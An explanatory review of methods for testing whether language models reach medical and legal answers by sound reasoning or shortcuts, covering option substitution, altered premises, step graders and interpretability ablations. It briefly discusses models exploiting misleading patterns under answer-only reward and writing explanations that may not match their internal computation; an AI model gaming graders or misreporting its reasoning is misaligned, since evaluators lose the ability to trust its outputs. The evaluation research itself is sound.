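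All of the work on model internals used small open models, and the scores require probabilities that many companies don't release. The results therefore can't show whether larger commercial models depend on name endings for drugs they know well. The behavioural tests included larger models, with both real and invented names, but a correct answer about a real drug doesn't show whether the model used the ending or knew the drug.

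### Removing the familiar answer

Another cue in multiple-choice questions is that one option can look better than the others. Researchers can test for this by replacing the correct option with "None of the above". A model that works out the answer should then choose "None of the above", but one that picks whichever option seems least wrong will choose one of the others.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and gave the models worked examples in which that option was correct. Accuracy fell sharply. Apart from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, no model chose the new option more than 48.5% of the time in any setting. These models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the result shows how a high score can depend on the right answer being listed.

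The replacement doesn't work for every question. If a question asks for the most likely diagnosis and the tester removes the best option, one of the remaining diagnoses becomes the most likely on the list, and a sensible doctor might choose it. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), which compares humans and models, used a language model to check which questions were suitable for the new option.

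*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2024) describes an exam in which "None of the above" was the correct answer to every question. The researchers put each question to the models separately, so a model couldn't learn the pattern. Human test-takers would easily have recognised the pattern, so the researchers didn't give them this version, and there's no human score for comparison.

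Removing the correct option reveals which route a model used only if the shortcut leads to one of the remaining options. Suppose the question is which antibiotic the FDA forbids with simvastatin, and the options are clarithromycin, amoxicillin, doxycycline and cefalexin. Replacing clarithromycin with "None of the above" leaves no macrolide on the list, so the macrolide rule and the enzyme mechanism both lead to "None of the above". If the tester also replaces cefalexin with azithromycin, the macrolide rule leads to azithromycin, while the mechanism still leads to "None of the above".

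### Altering the evidence

A tester can also keep a familiar drug and change a fact about it, for example by stating in the prompt that azithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4 in this exercise. A model that uses the mechanism should then predict a higher simvastatin level, while a model that repeats a memorised pair should still predict little effect. The tester can make the opposite change to clarithromycin to check that the model isn't just becoming more cautious.

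Mohan and Karaletsos used this design when they reversed the effect of ceftriaxone in the premise. o4-mini's answer fitted the drug's usual effect and contradicted the altered one, so the model may have relied on familiar knowledge instead of the premise.

If the prompt in such a test simply claims that azithromycin is a strong inhibitor, a careful model may reject the claim because it's false, as a doctor would want it to. The tester would then mistake a sensible refusal for a memorised answer. Telling the model to assume the change for the sake of the exercise removes most of this ambiguity. Using an invented drug removes it completely, because the model has learned nothing about the drug that could conflict with the prompt.

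### Misleading cues in human rights cases

Lawyers use class associations too. "Auditors owe outside investors no duty of care" is a useful generalisation, but many courts make an exception when the auditors knew that a particular investor would rely on their report. A lawyer who doesn't check for this exception will still be right about most investors. The missing check would show in a case where the audit firm sent its report directly to the investor, knowing that she would use it to decide whether to buy.

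Systems that predict court decisions can pick up cues with much less legal meaning. T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that surface signals could mislead such systems. These signals came from how researchers had assembled the collection of cases and from the kinds of cases in it. For example, if the court found a violation in most of a collection's cases against one country, a system could predict a violation whenever it saw that country's name and score well on other cases from the same collection.

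The researchers used legal expertise to identify information that predicted the outcome but was legally irrelevant, then applied adversarial training. Typically, one part of the system is trained to recover the unwanted cue from the system's internal activity, and training penalises the rest of the system whenever that part succeeds. The system gradually learns to make predictions without keeping the cue in a form that part can read.

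T.Y.S.S and colleagues compared the words that most influenced the predictions with passages that experts had marked as relevant. The adjusted system consistently matched the experts better than systems trained only to predict outcomes. This is indirect evidence that the training moved the system towards legally relevant text. A system can still use the right passage badly, or rely on a cue that nobody thought to remove.

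The following year, members of the same group found that two human rights specialists agreed only slightly about which words mattered. A better match with one expert's marks might therefore partly reflect that expert's preferences. Namazov and colleagues avoided some of this problem because their test didn't require a match with the first expert's marks.

Discriminating cases would test the cue more directly. A researcher could change only the country's name in a case and check whether the prediction changes. This test is fair only if the country is irrelevant to the complaint. If the court has repeatedly found a country's prisons overcrowded, a lawyer has some reason to expect the same problem in a new case from one of those prisons. The country then supports a default assumption, as a drug class does, and evidence about the applicant's own cell should replace that assumption. The researcher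 would therefore need cases that describe the cell in detail, including some in which a country with a bad record had provided adequate conditions.

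## Checking written reasoning when several routes are acceptable

Changing the country's name in a human rights case tests one cue at a time. When a model writes out its reasoning, a tester can also read the steps. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic graders. Some compare each step with a stored solution, the medical literature, or a list of checks that a diagnosis requires. Others score a step by the chance that it leads to the right answer. The grading method largely determines how a grader treats a sound route that its designers didn't foresee.

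The case of the young woman with type 1 diabetes can test all of these graders. One physician diagnosed ketoacidosis from her anion gap, and the other from her missed insulin, deep breathing and fruity breath. Suppose a model gives a third answer: "Her blood sugar is 32 mmol/l. In type 1 diabetes, sugar this high means ketoacidosis, which also explains the vomiting." The diagnosis is right and the text is fluent, but the same reasoning would lead to a misdiagnosis for a patient in the hyperosmolar state. A good grader should accept both physicians' answers and reject the model's.

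### Matching a reference graph

Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCEG*, built a grader to train a medical model. They worried that a model rewarded only for right answers would learn to exploit misleading patterns, so they wanted to reward its steps too. They made a reference for each question like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers the question and explains its answer. It has up to four attempts, and the researchers keep the first explanation that ends in the right answer.
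2. Three other models break the explanation into triplets, such as "high anion gap / suggests / ketones". A triplet stays if at least two of the models extract it.
3. Starting from the right answer, a program works backward and collects everything that leads to it.
4. The program deletes direct links where a longer path exists. If A leads to B and B leads to C, it removes any link straight from A to C.

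The dataset has about 10,000 cases. Each graph comes from a single explanation, so it mostly records one way of reaching the answer. The fourth step also removes the compressed links that experts use, such as a direct link from damaged heart muscle to fluid in the lungs.

To grade an answer, a model extracts its triplets and a program compares them with the reference:

node coverage = average similarity of each reference node to the closest node in the answer

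structural correctness = reference triplets found in the answer ÷ all reference triplets

chain completeness = reference triplets in the largest connected group of those found ÷ all reference triplets

Suppose the reference for the young woman runs from low bicarbonate to metabolic acidosis, then to a high anion gap, ketones and ketoacidosis. That makes five nodes and four triplets. The second physician mentions acidosis, ketones and ketoacidosis, but the only reference link she uses is the one from ketones to ketoacidosis. If every missing node has a similarity of 0.6 to the closest thing in the answer, the scores are:

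| Answer | Node coverage | Structural correctness | Chain completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anion gap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| History and examination | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blood sugar alone | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

On two of the three measures, the second physician scores much closer to the sugar answer than to her colleague.

The formulas also don't penalize errors outside the reference. A model could recite the whole path, wrongly add that acidity produces the ketones, and still get full marks. The instructions for extracting triplets call for adding missing steps that are clinically essential, such as a biopsy between finding a lump and diagnosing cancer. If the extractor followed the same instructions when it read the model's answer, the model might get credit for steps it never wrote.

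Mu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to check 1,000 of the explanations against the publications the cases came from. By its count, the explanations contained 82% of the key evidence, which suggests that the references are fairly complete accounts of one route. Human experts also scored 500 answers for overall reasoning quality, and 73.6% of the automatic quality scores were within half a point of theirs. This supports the scores from the models that judged the finished text, but it doesn't test the graphs.

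Training with the graph scores raised accuracy from 72.0% to 75.4% on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, and from 28.7% to 31.6% on open-ended case reports. Rewarding only the final answer brought marginal gains. The paper reports a headline average of 58.6% for the three tests closest to the training data, but the three individual scores average 56.9%, so that figure is less reliable.

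When the researchers rewarded the model for matching the larger, unpruned graph, performance collapsed. They suggest that too much supervision may discourage exploration. This fits the concern about single references, since a reward that requires more details of one route also penalises other sound routes more heavily.

### Looking the step up

*Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process reward model trained to check steps against medical documents. For each training question, a model wrote 16 solutions and a search program retrieved relevant passages. A larger model then marked each step right or wrong, using the passages and the correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter model learned from these marks to score steps using the passages but not the answer. Each solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

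Medical experts marked 180 steps from 30 solutions to six questions. The larger model's marks correlated with theirs at 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement) on the easier questions and 0.71 on the harder ones. These are good results, but six questions cover very little of medicine.

A grader of this kind could accept both routes to a diagnosis of ketoacidosis, because a textbook chapter will usually describe both the breath and the blood results. It could also reject the sugar answer if the passages explained the hyperosmolar state.

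However, the verdict depends on which passages the search finds. Yun and colleagues search with the question and one solution. During training they use a solution that reached the right answer, and afterwards they pick one at random. If that solution relies on the anion gap, the passages may cover acid-base chemistry but not the smell of acetone. The second physician's steps would then lack support only because a different solution guided the search.

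A grader that can search more than once avoids some of this problem. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a solution, look up the information it needs, and search again after reading the results. It could look up fruity breath when it reached that step. At the end, it gives its reasons and judges whether the whole solution is free of errors.

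The researchers used this grader to filter 32 solutions per question from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and took the most common answer among those that passed. Accuracy on MedQA was 75.3%, compared with 61.0% for a single solution and 66.4% for the most common answer without filtering. The grader's ability to search seems to have contributed little to this gain. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 69.6% with a trained grader that couldn't search and 70.5% with one that could.

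These results show that the grader helps select correct answers, but not that it identifies the faulty steps. Its training labels covered whole solutions and came from Yun and colleagues' dataset. Zhang and colleagues describe the labels as human-annotated, which is hard to reconcile with the original account that the dataset cost less than $20. If a label reflects only whether the final answer was correct, the grader will learn to approve the sugar answer.

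Zhang and colleagues also warn that their collection of abstracts and textbooks may lack regional guidelines. For ketoacidosis, the verdict could depend on whether the search returned American or British criteria.

### Estimating the chance of a right answer

A grader can also work without references or documents. *MedS3* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives each step a value equal to how often the model answers correctly when it continues from that step. The number of tries falls from 15 at the first step to three by the fifth. The researchers then adjust each value using the values of the steps that follow.

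This method treats both physicians fairly if the model can reach the diagnosis from either one's findings. Nobody has to list the routes beforehand. But the method rewards whatever predicts the right answer, including any shortcut. The sugar answer would also score well, because most young patients with type 1 diabetes, very high sugar and vomiting do have ketoacidosis.

Jiang and colleagues recognised that a model can recover from a false step and still answer correctly. They therefore added a penalty when a step lowers the value. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values of three successive steps and v₂ is below v₁, the middle step's label is

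label = v₂ − max(0, v₁ − v₃), rounded up to a whole number

Suppose the values are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. The result is 0.3 − (0.8 − 0.4) = −0.1, which rounds up to 0, so the step counts as wrong. If the third value were 0.7, the result would be 0.2, which rounds up to 1, so the step would count as right because the reasoning recovered. The penalty can catch a misleading step, but not a shortcut that keeps the value high.

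Rounding up also makes the labels lenient. On a question with five options, a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in 15 tries about 96% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁵), so an empty first step would usually have a value above zero and count as correct. With three tries, the chance is 49%. Real models don't guess independently, but the calculation shows how a step's label can depend on its position as well as its content.

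The opposite error is marking down a sound step that comes before a mistake. Yun and colleagues describe a solution for a patient with eye symptoms from Graves' disease, an autoimmune thyroid condition. The first two steps correctly pointed to a thyroid problem, but a later step attributed the double vision to overactive nerves instead of the immune system, and the answer was wrong. The two sound steps scored poorly on labels based on the chance of success but passed on the document-based labels. On the harder questions in the expert check, the chance-based labels correlated with the experts' marks at only 0.31 to 0.34.

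Using Jiang and colleagues' grader to choose the best of 32 solutions raised average accuracy across 11 medical datasets from 68.4% to 73.1%. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge the quality of the reasoning and told it that each final answer was correct. They acknowledge that the chance of success isn't the best way to value an intermediate step and hope to add human evaluation.

### Checking what a diagnosis requires

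*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) starts from the idea that a diagnosis creates duties. For example, a doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lungs should consider scans, assess the risk and look for other causes of breathlessness. Cao and Chen built profiles of lung diseases from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the disease's typical features, findings for and against it, similar diseases, important tests, and the conditions for closing the case. The grader marks each duty as satisfied, unresolved or violated. Missing information counts as unresolved, not as a negative finding.

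A profile for ketoacidosis could use the three criteria in the 2024 consensus report: diabetes or raised glucose, raised ketones, and acidosis. It could also require the doctor to consider the hyperosmolar state. The first physician has established acidosis but still needs to measure ketones. The second has good reason to suspect raised ketones and acidosis but still needs to test for them. Neither has violated a duty, and both can reach a conclusion once the results arrive. The sugar answer satisfies only the first criterion, so stopping there would violate a duty.

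This grader reaches the right verdict on all three answers without a list of routes, and it distinguishes suspecting ketoacidosis from establishing it. But its verdicts depend on who writes the profile. If the author made the anion gap a required test, the second physician would fail again. The grader may also penalize an expert who ruled out an alternative without recording it, and reward a model that names every alternative without considering any of them.

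Cao and Chen tested models on 188 complex lung cases, with the evidence presented in three stages. Specialists had separated required items from optional but acceptable ones, so a model didn't have to reproduce one fixed list. A language model scored the responses.

Correcting GPT-5.5's lists of diagnoses and tests with the profiles raised its score for revising a diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.68 and for planning tests from 0.24 to 0.64. Its score for the final diagnosis rose less, from 0.60 to 0.71. The corrections could directly add missing diagnoses and tests, which the scoring rewarded, so the larger gains don't necessarily mean the model reasoned better. Profiles written by specialists did only slightly better than the automatically extracted ones.

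### Supplying a specialist's earlier steps

A tester can avoid some disagreements about routes by giving the model an expert's earlier reasoning and grading only what follows. Cao and Chen did this in another experiment. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.30 when it worked from its own lists of diagnoses and tests. It rose to 0.36 with a specialist's lists for the first stage, and to 0.88 with them for both.

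The jump could mean that the model's main weakness is in the middle of a case. But the model normally gets results only for tests it has ordered, so a specialist's list may also give it more evidence. By the second stage, the specialist's list of possible diagnoses may well include the answer. It is also puzzling that Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller and older model, scored 0.56 with its own lists, almost twice GPT-5.5's score.

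Even without these problems, this design tests only whether a model can finish a specialist's reasoning along a route the specialist has already chosen. That is useful if the model will take over cases from specialists, but it can't show whether the model's own route would have been acceptable.

### Testing the graders

A grader needs testing too, preferably on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution includes an invented blood test result, later steps rely on it, and the diagnosis of the patient's tumour is still correct. The benchmark contains 6,500 test questions, each with one correct solution and one faulty version of it, and 113,910 marked steps in total.

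They built it from seven sets of medical questions. Some came with expert explanations, and language models wrote solutions for the rest. The researchers turned each solution into a graph, using a pruning step like the one in Mu and colleagues. Models then inserted 14 types of error, such as deleting a necessary step, reversing cause and effect, omitting a safety check or considering too few diagnoses.

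Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. In a subset of 1,000 questions, physicians independently marked 5,763 steps and agreed on 84.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. That kappa is much higher than the 0.24 for the two human rights specialists who marked relevant facts. But the tasks differ, and an inserted error is probably easier to recognise than a relevant fact.

The researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it. They dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the corrections failed this vote. Some of the rejected corrections may have been mistakes, but others may have concerned steps on which a competent physician and the models differed, and these would have been useful for studying alternative routes. The public release keeps the original annotations, so other researchers can examine them.

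The benchmark's overall score gives equal weight to finding faulty steps and recognising correct ones. The table shows why a single figure isn't enough. Zheng and colleagues report all the values except the two marked "about", which are estimated from the other scores.

| Grader | Overall score | Faulty steps found | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% | about 74% |
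| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Meditron3-8B | 46.8 | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| Reward model of Yun and colleagues | 56.1 | 83.8% | about 40% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the benchmark's own data | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |

QwQ-32B finds most errors because it rejects almost everything. The reward model of Yun and colleagues is less extreme, but it still seems to reject more than half of the correct steps on this benchmark, even though its training labels matched experts well on six questions. A developer who used it to train another model would often penalise sound reasoning.

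The trained Qwen3-8B found 97.5% of altered numbers but only 53.4% of errors involving a missing prerequisite. Alternative routes also cause the most trouble when steps are missing, because a gap may be a real omission or the kind of compression an experienced physician uses.

This grader wrongly flagged only 2.0% of the correct solutions. But the test includes just one correct solution per question, which the researchers prepared in the same way as the grader's training data, so this figure can't show how often the grader would reject a second sound solution. The grader also found 96.8% of the errors in which the reasoning wrongly dismisses other possibilities, but this doesn't show that it would accept a different solution. To test that, researchers could ask physicians to write a second sound solution for each question, with different intermediate steps, and report how many of these each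 grader accepts.

Finding faulty steps and choosing right answers are also different skills. When the trained grader picked the best of 64 solutions, it did worse than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by its scores beat simple majority voting in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

### A legal claim with two grounds

The same grading methods could apply to law. The investor who sued her auditors did so after seven years, when the limit was six, and they owed her no duty. Suppose the tester's reference dismisses the claim as late. One model's answer gives that reason, another's relies on the missing duty, and a third's treats the claim as late but misstates the limit as five years.

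| Basis for comparison | Late, six-year limit | No duty | Late, five-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference graph | Accept | Reject | Probably accept |
| Retrieved law | Accept | Accept if the search covers duty | Reject if the search finds the limit |
| Chance of predicting dismissal | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Duties of the conclusion | Accept | Accept | Reject if the list requires the correct limit |

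The reference graph accepts the false answer because similarity measures often miss differences as small as the one between "five-year limit" and "six-year limit". It also rejects the answer that cites the missing duty, which is a mistake unless the question is why a particular judge dismissed the claim.

Retrieval has an extra difficulty in law because the grader must find the law that applies in the right place and at the right time. A real statute from another state could contradict a correct step. The grader may also need to check whether a higher court has overruled a case since the document was published.

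In law, a checklist of what an answer must show works only if the requirements depend on the answer's conclusion. An answer that upholds a claim must show that all four conditions are met, but an answer that dismisses it only has to show that one is not. A grader that required every answer to address all four would reject good dismissals that address only one.

### More references, rubrics and panels

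The simplest remedy for a single reference is to add more. The grader should compare an answer with each complete route and keep the best score:

score = highest match with any one reference

Averaging scores across references would penalise an answer for not following several routes at once. Letting the answer combine pieces from different references could reward a chain of reasoning that no expert would accept.

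Every added reference also gives an unsound answer another chance to pass. Suppose an unsound answer has a 5% chance of matching any one reference closely enough to pass. With nine references, about the average for the legal cases in *HOLogicBench*, the chance of at least one match would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹) if the matches were independent. The chance would be lower if the references were related. In medicine, the list of routes will stay incomplete, and each new reference takes an expert's time.

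A rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should contain, can cover many routes with less work. For the young woman, one item could be "gives adequate evidence of ketones", with a blood test or a fruity breath as examples. The standard for "adequate" could depend on whether the question asks for a suspected or an established diagnosis. For the investor, the item could be "establishes at least one defect that defeats the claim". This wording allows different routes without requiring any particular one. But a grader might give credit for just stating "Lactic acidosis is unlikely", whether or not anything in the case supports it, so each item also needs to require the evidence.

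Expert panels can judge routes that nobody listed. Asking the experts whether the model's step is acceptable gives a sound minority route a better chance than asking what each of them would do, which measures popularity, as in script concordance tests. The tester must then choose how many experts have to accept the step. If one is enough, some bad steps will pass, but if all must agree, the panel will reject legitimate alternatives.

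Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that expert review improves a grader. They trained theirs with and without the physicians' corrections. With the corrections, the grader raised at least one false alarm on 2.1% of correct solutions, compared with 5.6% without them, and it found 76.7% of faulty steps, compared with 70.1%.

For most medical and legal questions, a rubric based on duties, with documents to check the facts, is a better starting point than a reference graph. Experts can focus on the answers that the grader rejects, where unlisted routes are most likely to appear. They should also read a random sample of the accepted answers to find well-written mistakes that the grader missed.

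### When the written route isn't the real one

Even a perfect grader of written reasoning can't tell whether a model used the steps it wrote. The trainee who took his diagnosis from the ambulance note would get full marks for writing that he derived it from the anion gap. Similarly, models rarely mentioned name endings when they explained a drug's class.

Mu and colleagues compared their model with AlphaMed, which was trained only on final answers. Both models scored 75.41% on MedQA, but the judges, who looked only at correctly answered questions, rated AlphaMed's written reasoning consistently lower. Training on steps may have changed how Mu and colleagues' model works out its answers, or it may mainly have taught the model to write better explanations. The ratings fit both possibilities because the judges saw only the text.

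## Checking a model's internal computation when several routes may be active

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for intermediate steps there instead of relying on what the model writes. In medicine and law, however, a model may use several routes to the same answer at once, which makes tests designed for a single bridge entity harder to interpret.

### A diagnosis that the prompt didn't name

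Anthropic published an early medical example in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They gave it the case of a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. They had the model name the one other symptom it would ask about.

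The model's two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure and can damage organs such as the liver. The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, so if the diagnosis influenced the answer, the model must have supplied it.

The researchers first had to decide which internal activity counted as preeclampsia. Their method approximates the model with 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Some features responded most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", some to descriptions of its symptoms, and others to any text about the condition. The researchers grouped them all by hand into one node of the graph. Pregnancy contributed most to this node, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The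 node contributed to nodes for visual problems and protein in the urine. The graph also contained features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which can cause pain in the same place.

Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the preeclampsia features in the model itself. This switched off the features for preeclampsia's symptoms, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. With the main diagnosis suppressed, the alternative apparently determined the answer.

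### What one textbook case can show

This is good evidence that the model's answer to this prompt depended on an intermediate diagnosis. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effect of inhibiting them, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the result. The new answer was also a sensible question about another disease, whereas general damage to the model would more likely have produced an irrelevant one.

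The experiment reveals less about how the model reached the diagnosis. A physician might recognise the pattern, or reason that damaged blood vessels can affect both the liver and the eyes. A careless physician might assume that any pregnant woman with high blood pressure has preeclampsia. Pregnancy and blood pressure could influence the diagnosis most in all three cases. A tester could detect the careless rule by changing the case so that the woman is 12 weeks pregnant, because preeclampsia rarely begins before 20 weeks.

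Preeclampsia is also an unusually easy step to find because it has a name, as Stevie Wonder does, and some of the features activate on that name.

The team's other medical graphs were less clear. In one, about a woman with a sudden, severe headache, the model produced a question about a stiff neck, mainly through features for bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis.

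The least clear case was a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, for whom the model suggested asking about chest pain. His swollen ankles and breathlessness contributed to features for heart failure, as expected. But the graph also contained features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle, and none of his symptoms contributed much to those. Asking about chest pain is useful because it helps distinguish the two conditions. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing how often each condition causes chest pain, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome influenced its choice. Features for general heart and circulation symptoms also contributed, so the choice may partly reflect a loose association between heart trouble and chest pain.

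The researchers write that the model "seems to employ many heuristics in parallel", some of them more clinically sound than others. They found parallel pathways for almost every prompt they studied, medical or not. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The two-step pathway therefore influenced the answer, although a shortcut was also active. A tester who asks whether this model reasoned or took a shortcut has to consider that it may have done both.

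These are also the cases where the method worked best. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did, so a route missing from a graph may still be present in the model.

### Removing one of two pathways

Parallel pathways make ablation results harder to interpret, because removing one pathway may not change the answer. Suppose a model is asked whether clarithromycin raises the level of simvastatin. Pathway A carries the fact that clarithromycin is a macrolide and adds 1.2 to the score for "yes". Pathway B carries the fact that it inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4 and adds 1.1. The model answers yes whenever the score is above 1.

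With both pathways intact, the score is 2.3. If a researcher removes only A, the score falls to 1.1, and if they remove only B, it falls to 1.2. The answer is still yes in both cases. It is overdetermined, meaning that either pathway is enough to produce it, and it changes only if the researcher removes both. Testing each pathway separately therefore suggests that neither matters, even though the model's answer depends entirely on the two of them.

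In a serial chain, B uses A's output. For example, A might carry the fact that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme, and B the consequence that simvastatin builds up. Removing either reduces the score to zero.

The table adds two other arrangements. In one, B is a backup that becomes active only when A is gone. In the other, A and B contribute 0.6 each, so the model needs both.

| Removed | A and B each suffice | A feeds B | B is an idle backup | A and B are too weak alone |
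|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3, yes | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes | 1.2, yes |
| A | 1.1, yes | 0, no | 1.1, yes | 0.6, no |
| B | 1.2, yes | 0, no | 1.2, yes | 0.6, no |
| A and B | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |

Single ablations distinguish two sufficient pathways from a serial chain, because removing one part changes the answer in a chain but not when either pathway is sufficient alone. The joint ablation is also necessary, because single ablations can't distinguish two sufficient pathways from two parts that the model doesn't use.

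The yes-or-no answers can't distinguish two active pathways from one pathway with a backup, so a researcher also needs the scores. Removing A lowers the score by 1.2 if B was already active, but by only 0.1 if B takes over. Such backups exist in real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites earlier studies in which some components took over when researchers removed others, or later layers compensated for the loss.

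Models are easier to examine than people in one respect. A judge who stops after finding that a claim is late makes the same rulings as a judge who also relies on the lack of a duty. If the judge were a model, a researcher could check whether the pathway for the missing duty was active before ablating anything.

Scores also help to distinguish a serial chain from two weak pathways, because removing one weak pathway leaves part of the score. A more direct check is whether removing A also stops B from activating. When Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the Dallas question, inhibiting the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but hardly affected the features that prepare the model to name a capital. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the capital-naming features but hardly affected those for Texas. Dallas and Texas therefore belong to one chain, and the request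 for a capital affects the answer through a separate route.

A model with a working enzyme pathway can still get the discriminating case, azithromycin, wrong. Azithromycin is a macrolide, so A still adds 1.2. If B adds nothing because azithromycin barely affects the enzyme, the score is 1.2 and the model wrongly answers yes. B has to subtract at least 0.2 for the model to answer correctly. A researcher could therefore prove that the model uses the enzyme mechanism for clarithromycin, and the model would still make the mistake on azithromycin that the macrolide rule predicts.

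The example is easy because someone has already labelled the pathways. In a real model, a researcher has to find which parts belong together, and testing every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs. Twelve parts take 4,096 runs, and 30 take over a billion. The 30 million features that Lindsey and colleagues used form about 450 trillion pairs.

### Several pathways or several descriptions

Two researchers who study the same answer may report different routes. The model may have several pathways, and each researcher found a different one. Or they may have found the same pathway and described it differently. For example, one might label a group of features "preeclampsia" and the other might label the same group "high blood pressure in pregnancy".

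A useful way to test whether two routes are distinct is to check if some change in the facts would defeat one but not the other. Pathways inside a model can be tested similarly, by checking if some intervention disables one and leaves the other working. No ablation could separate "preeclampsia" from "high blood pressure in pregnancy" if both labels refer to the same features.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own standards single out one explanation. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate. One of them computed XOR, a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

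- A or B, but not both
- A without B, or B without A

The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then interpreted the neurons in those circuits. In the other, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that represented its variables. Neurons passed this test only if intervening on them changed the network's output exactly as the same intervention on the variable changed the algorithm's output.

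Both searches produced several perfect results. Different circuits reproduced the network without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm passed the intervention test, and the same algorithm passed it at several places in the network.

Several interpretations of one circuit are clearly different descriptions of the same mechanism. It is harder to tell whether several circuits are separate pathways, because circuits can overlap and each result shows only that a circuit could do the job alone, not that the network uses it that way. The disagreements still go beyond detail, since the explanations that Méloux and colleagues compared had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, but named different algorithms or locations.

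Several explanations of a network may serve equally well if people want only to predict and control it, provided that the explanations also agree about new cases. An auditor who needs to know the actual basis for a decision would still have to choose between them.

### Changing Scar to Simba

Yavuz studied the question in ordinary language models, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Given a riddle about *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar", but after Goodfire's researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", the bridge entity. Removing 18 random neurons made little difference. The demonstration showed that the 18 chosen neurons affected the answer, but not that the model needed all of them or that no other group could play the same role.

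Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions and tested them on three small models, keeping those that a model answered correctly. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activity with activity from the first half of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The measure was

margin = score for the correct answer − score for the bridge entity

The answer flips when the margin falls below zero. With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets.

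| Model | Questions that all 12 neurons flipped | Smallest subset that flipped the answer | Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. In the last column, the two subsets share no neurons. Two researchers who each found a different subset might both call theirs the circuit for the question.

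These results don't show that the models have two routes to the answer. If two routes were each sufficient, disabling one would leave the answer unchanged, but interfering with either subset changed it. Many small contributions to one margin would explain this equally well. Suppose interfering with each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.6. If the margin starts at 3, interfering with any six neurons flips the answer, so the group contains two separate sets that can each flip it. If the margin starts at 5, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, so any two such sets must overlap.

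Yavuz's data fit this account. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, 13 had separate subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

The evidence for the separate subsets is also weaker than for the main result, because Yavuz identified them from the margin without checking what the model would write. The exception is the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, for which Yavuz generated answers with four subsets of four neurons. The model answered "Simba" each time, but all four subsets shared the same two neurons. However, the search covered only 12 selected neurons per question, so it would have missed any alternatives elsewhere in the model.

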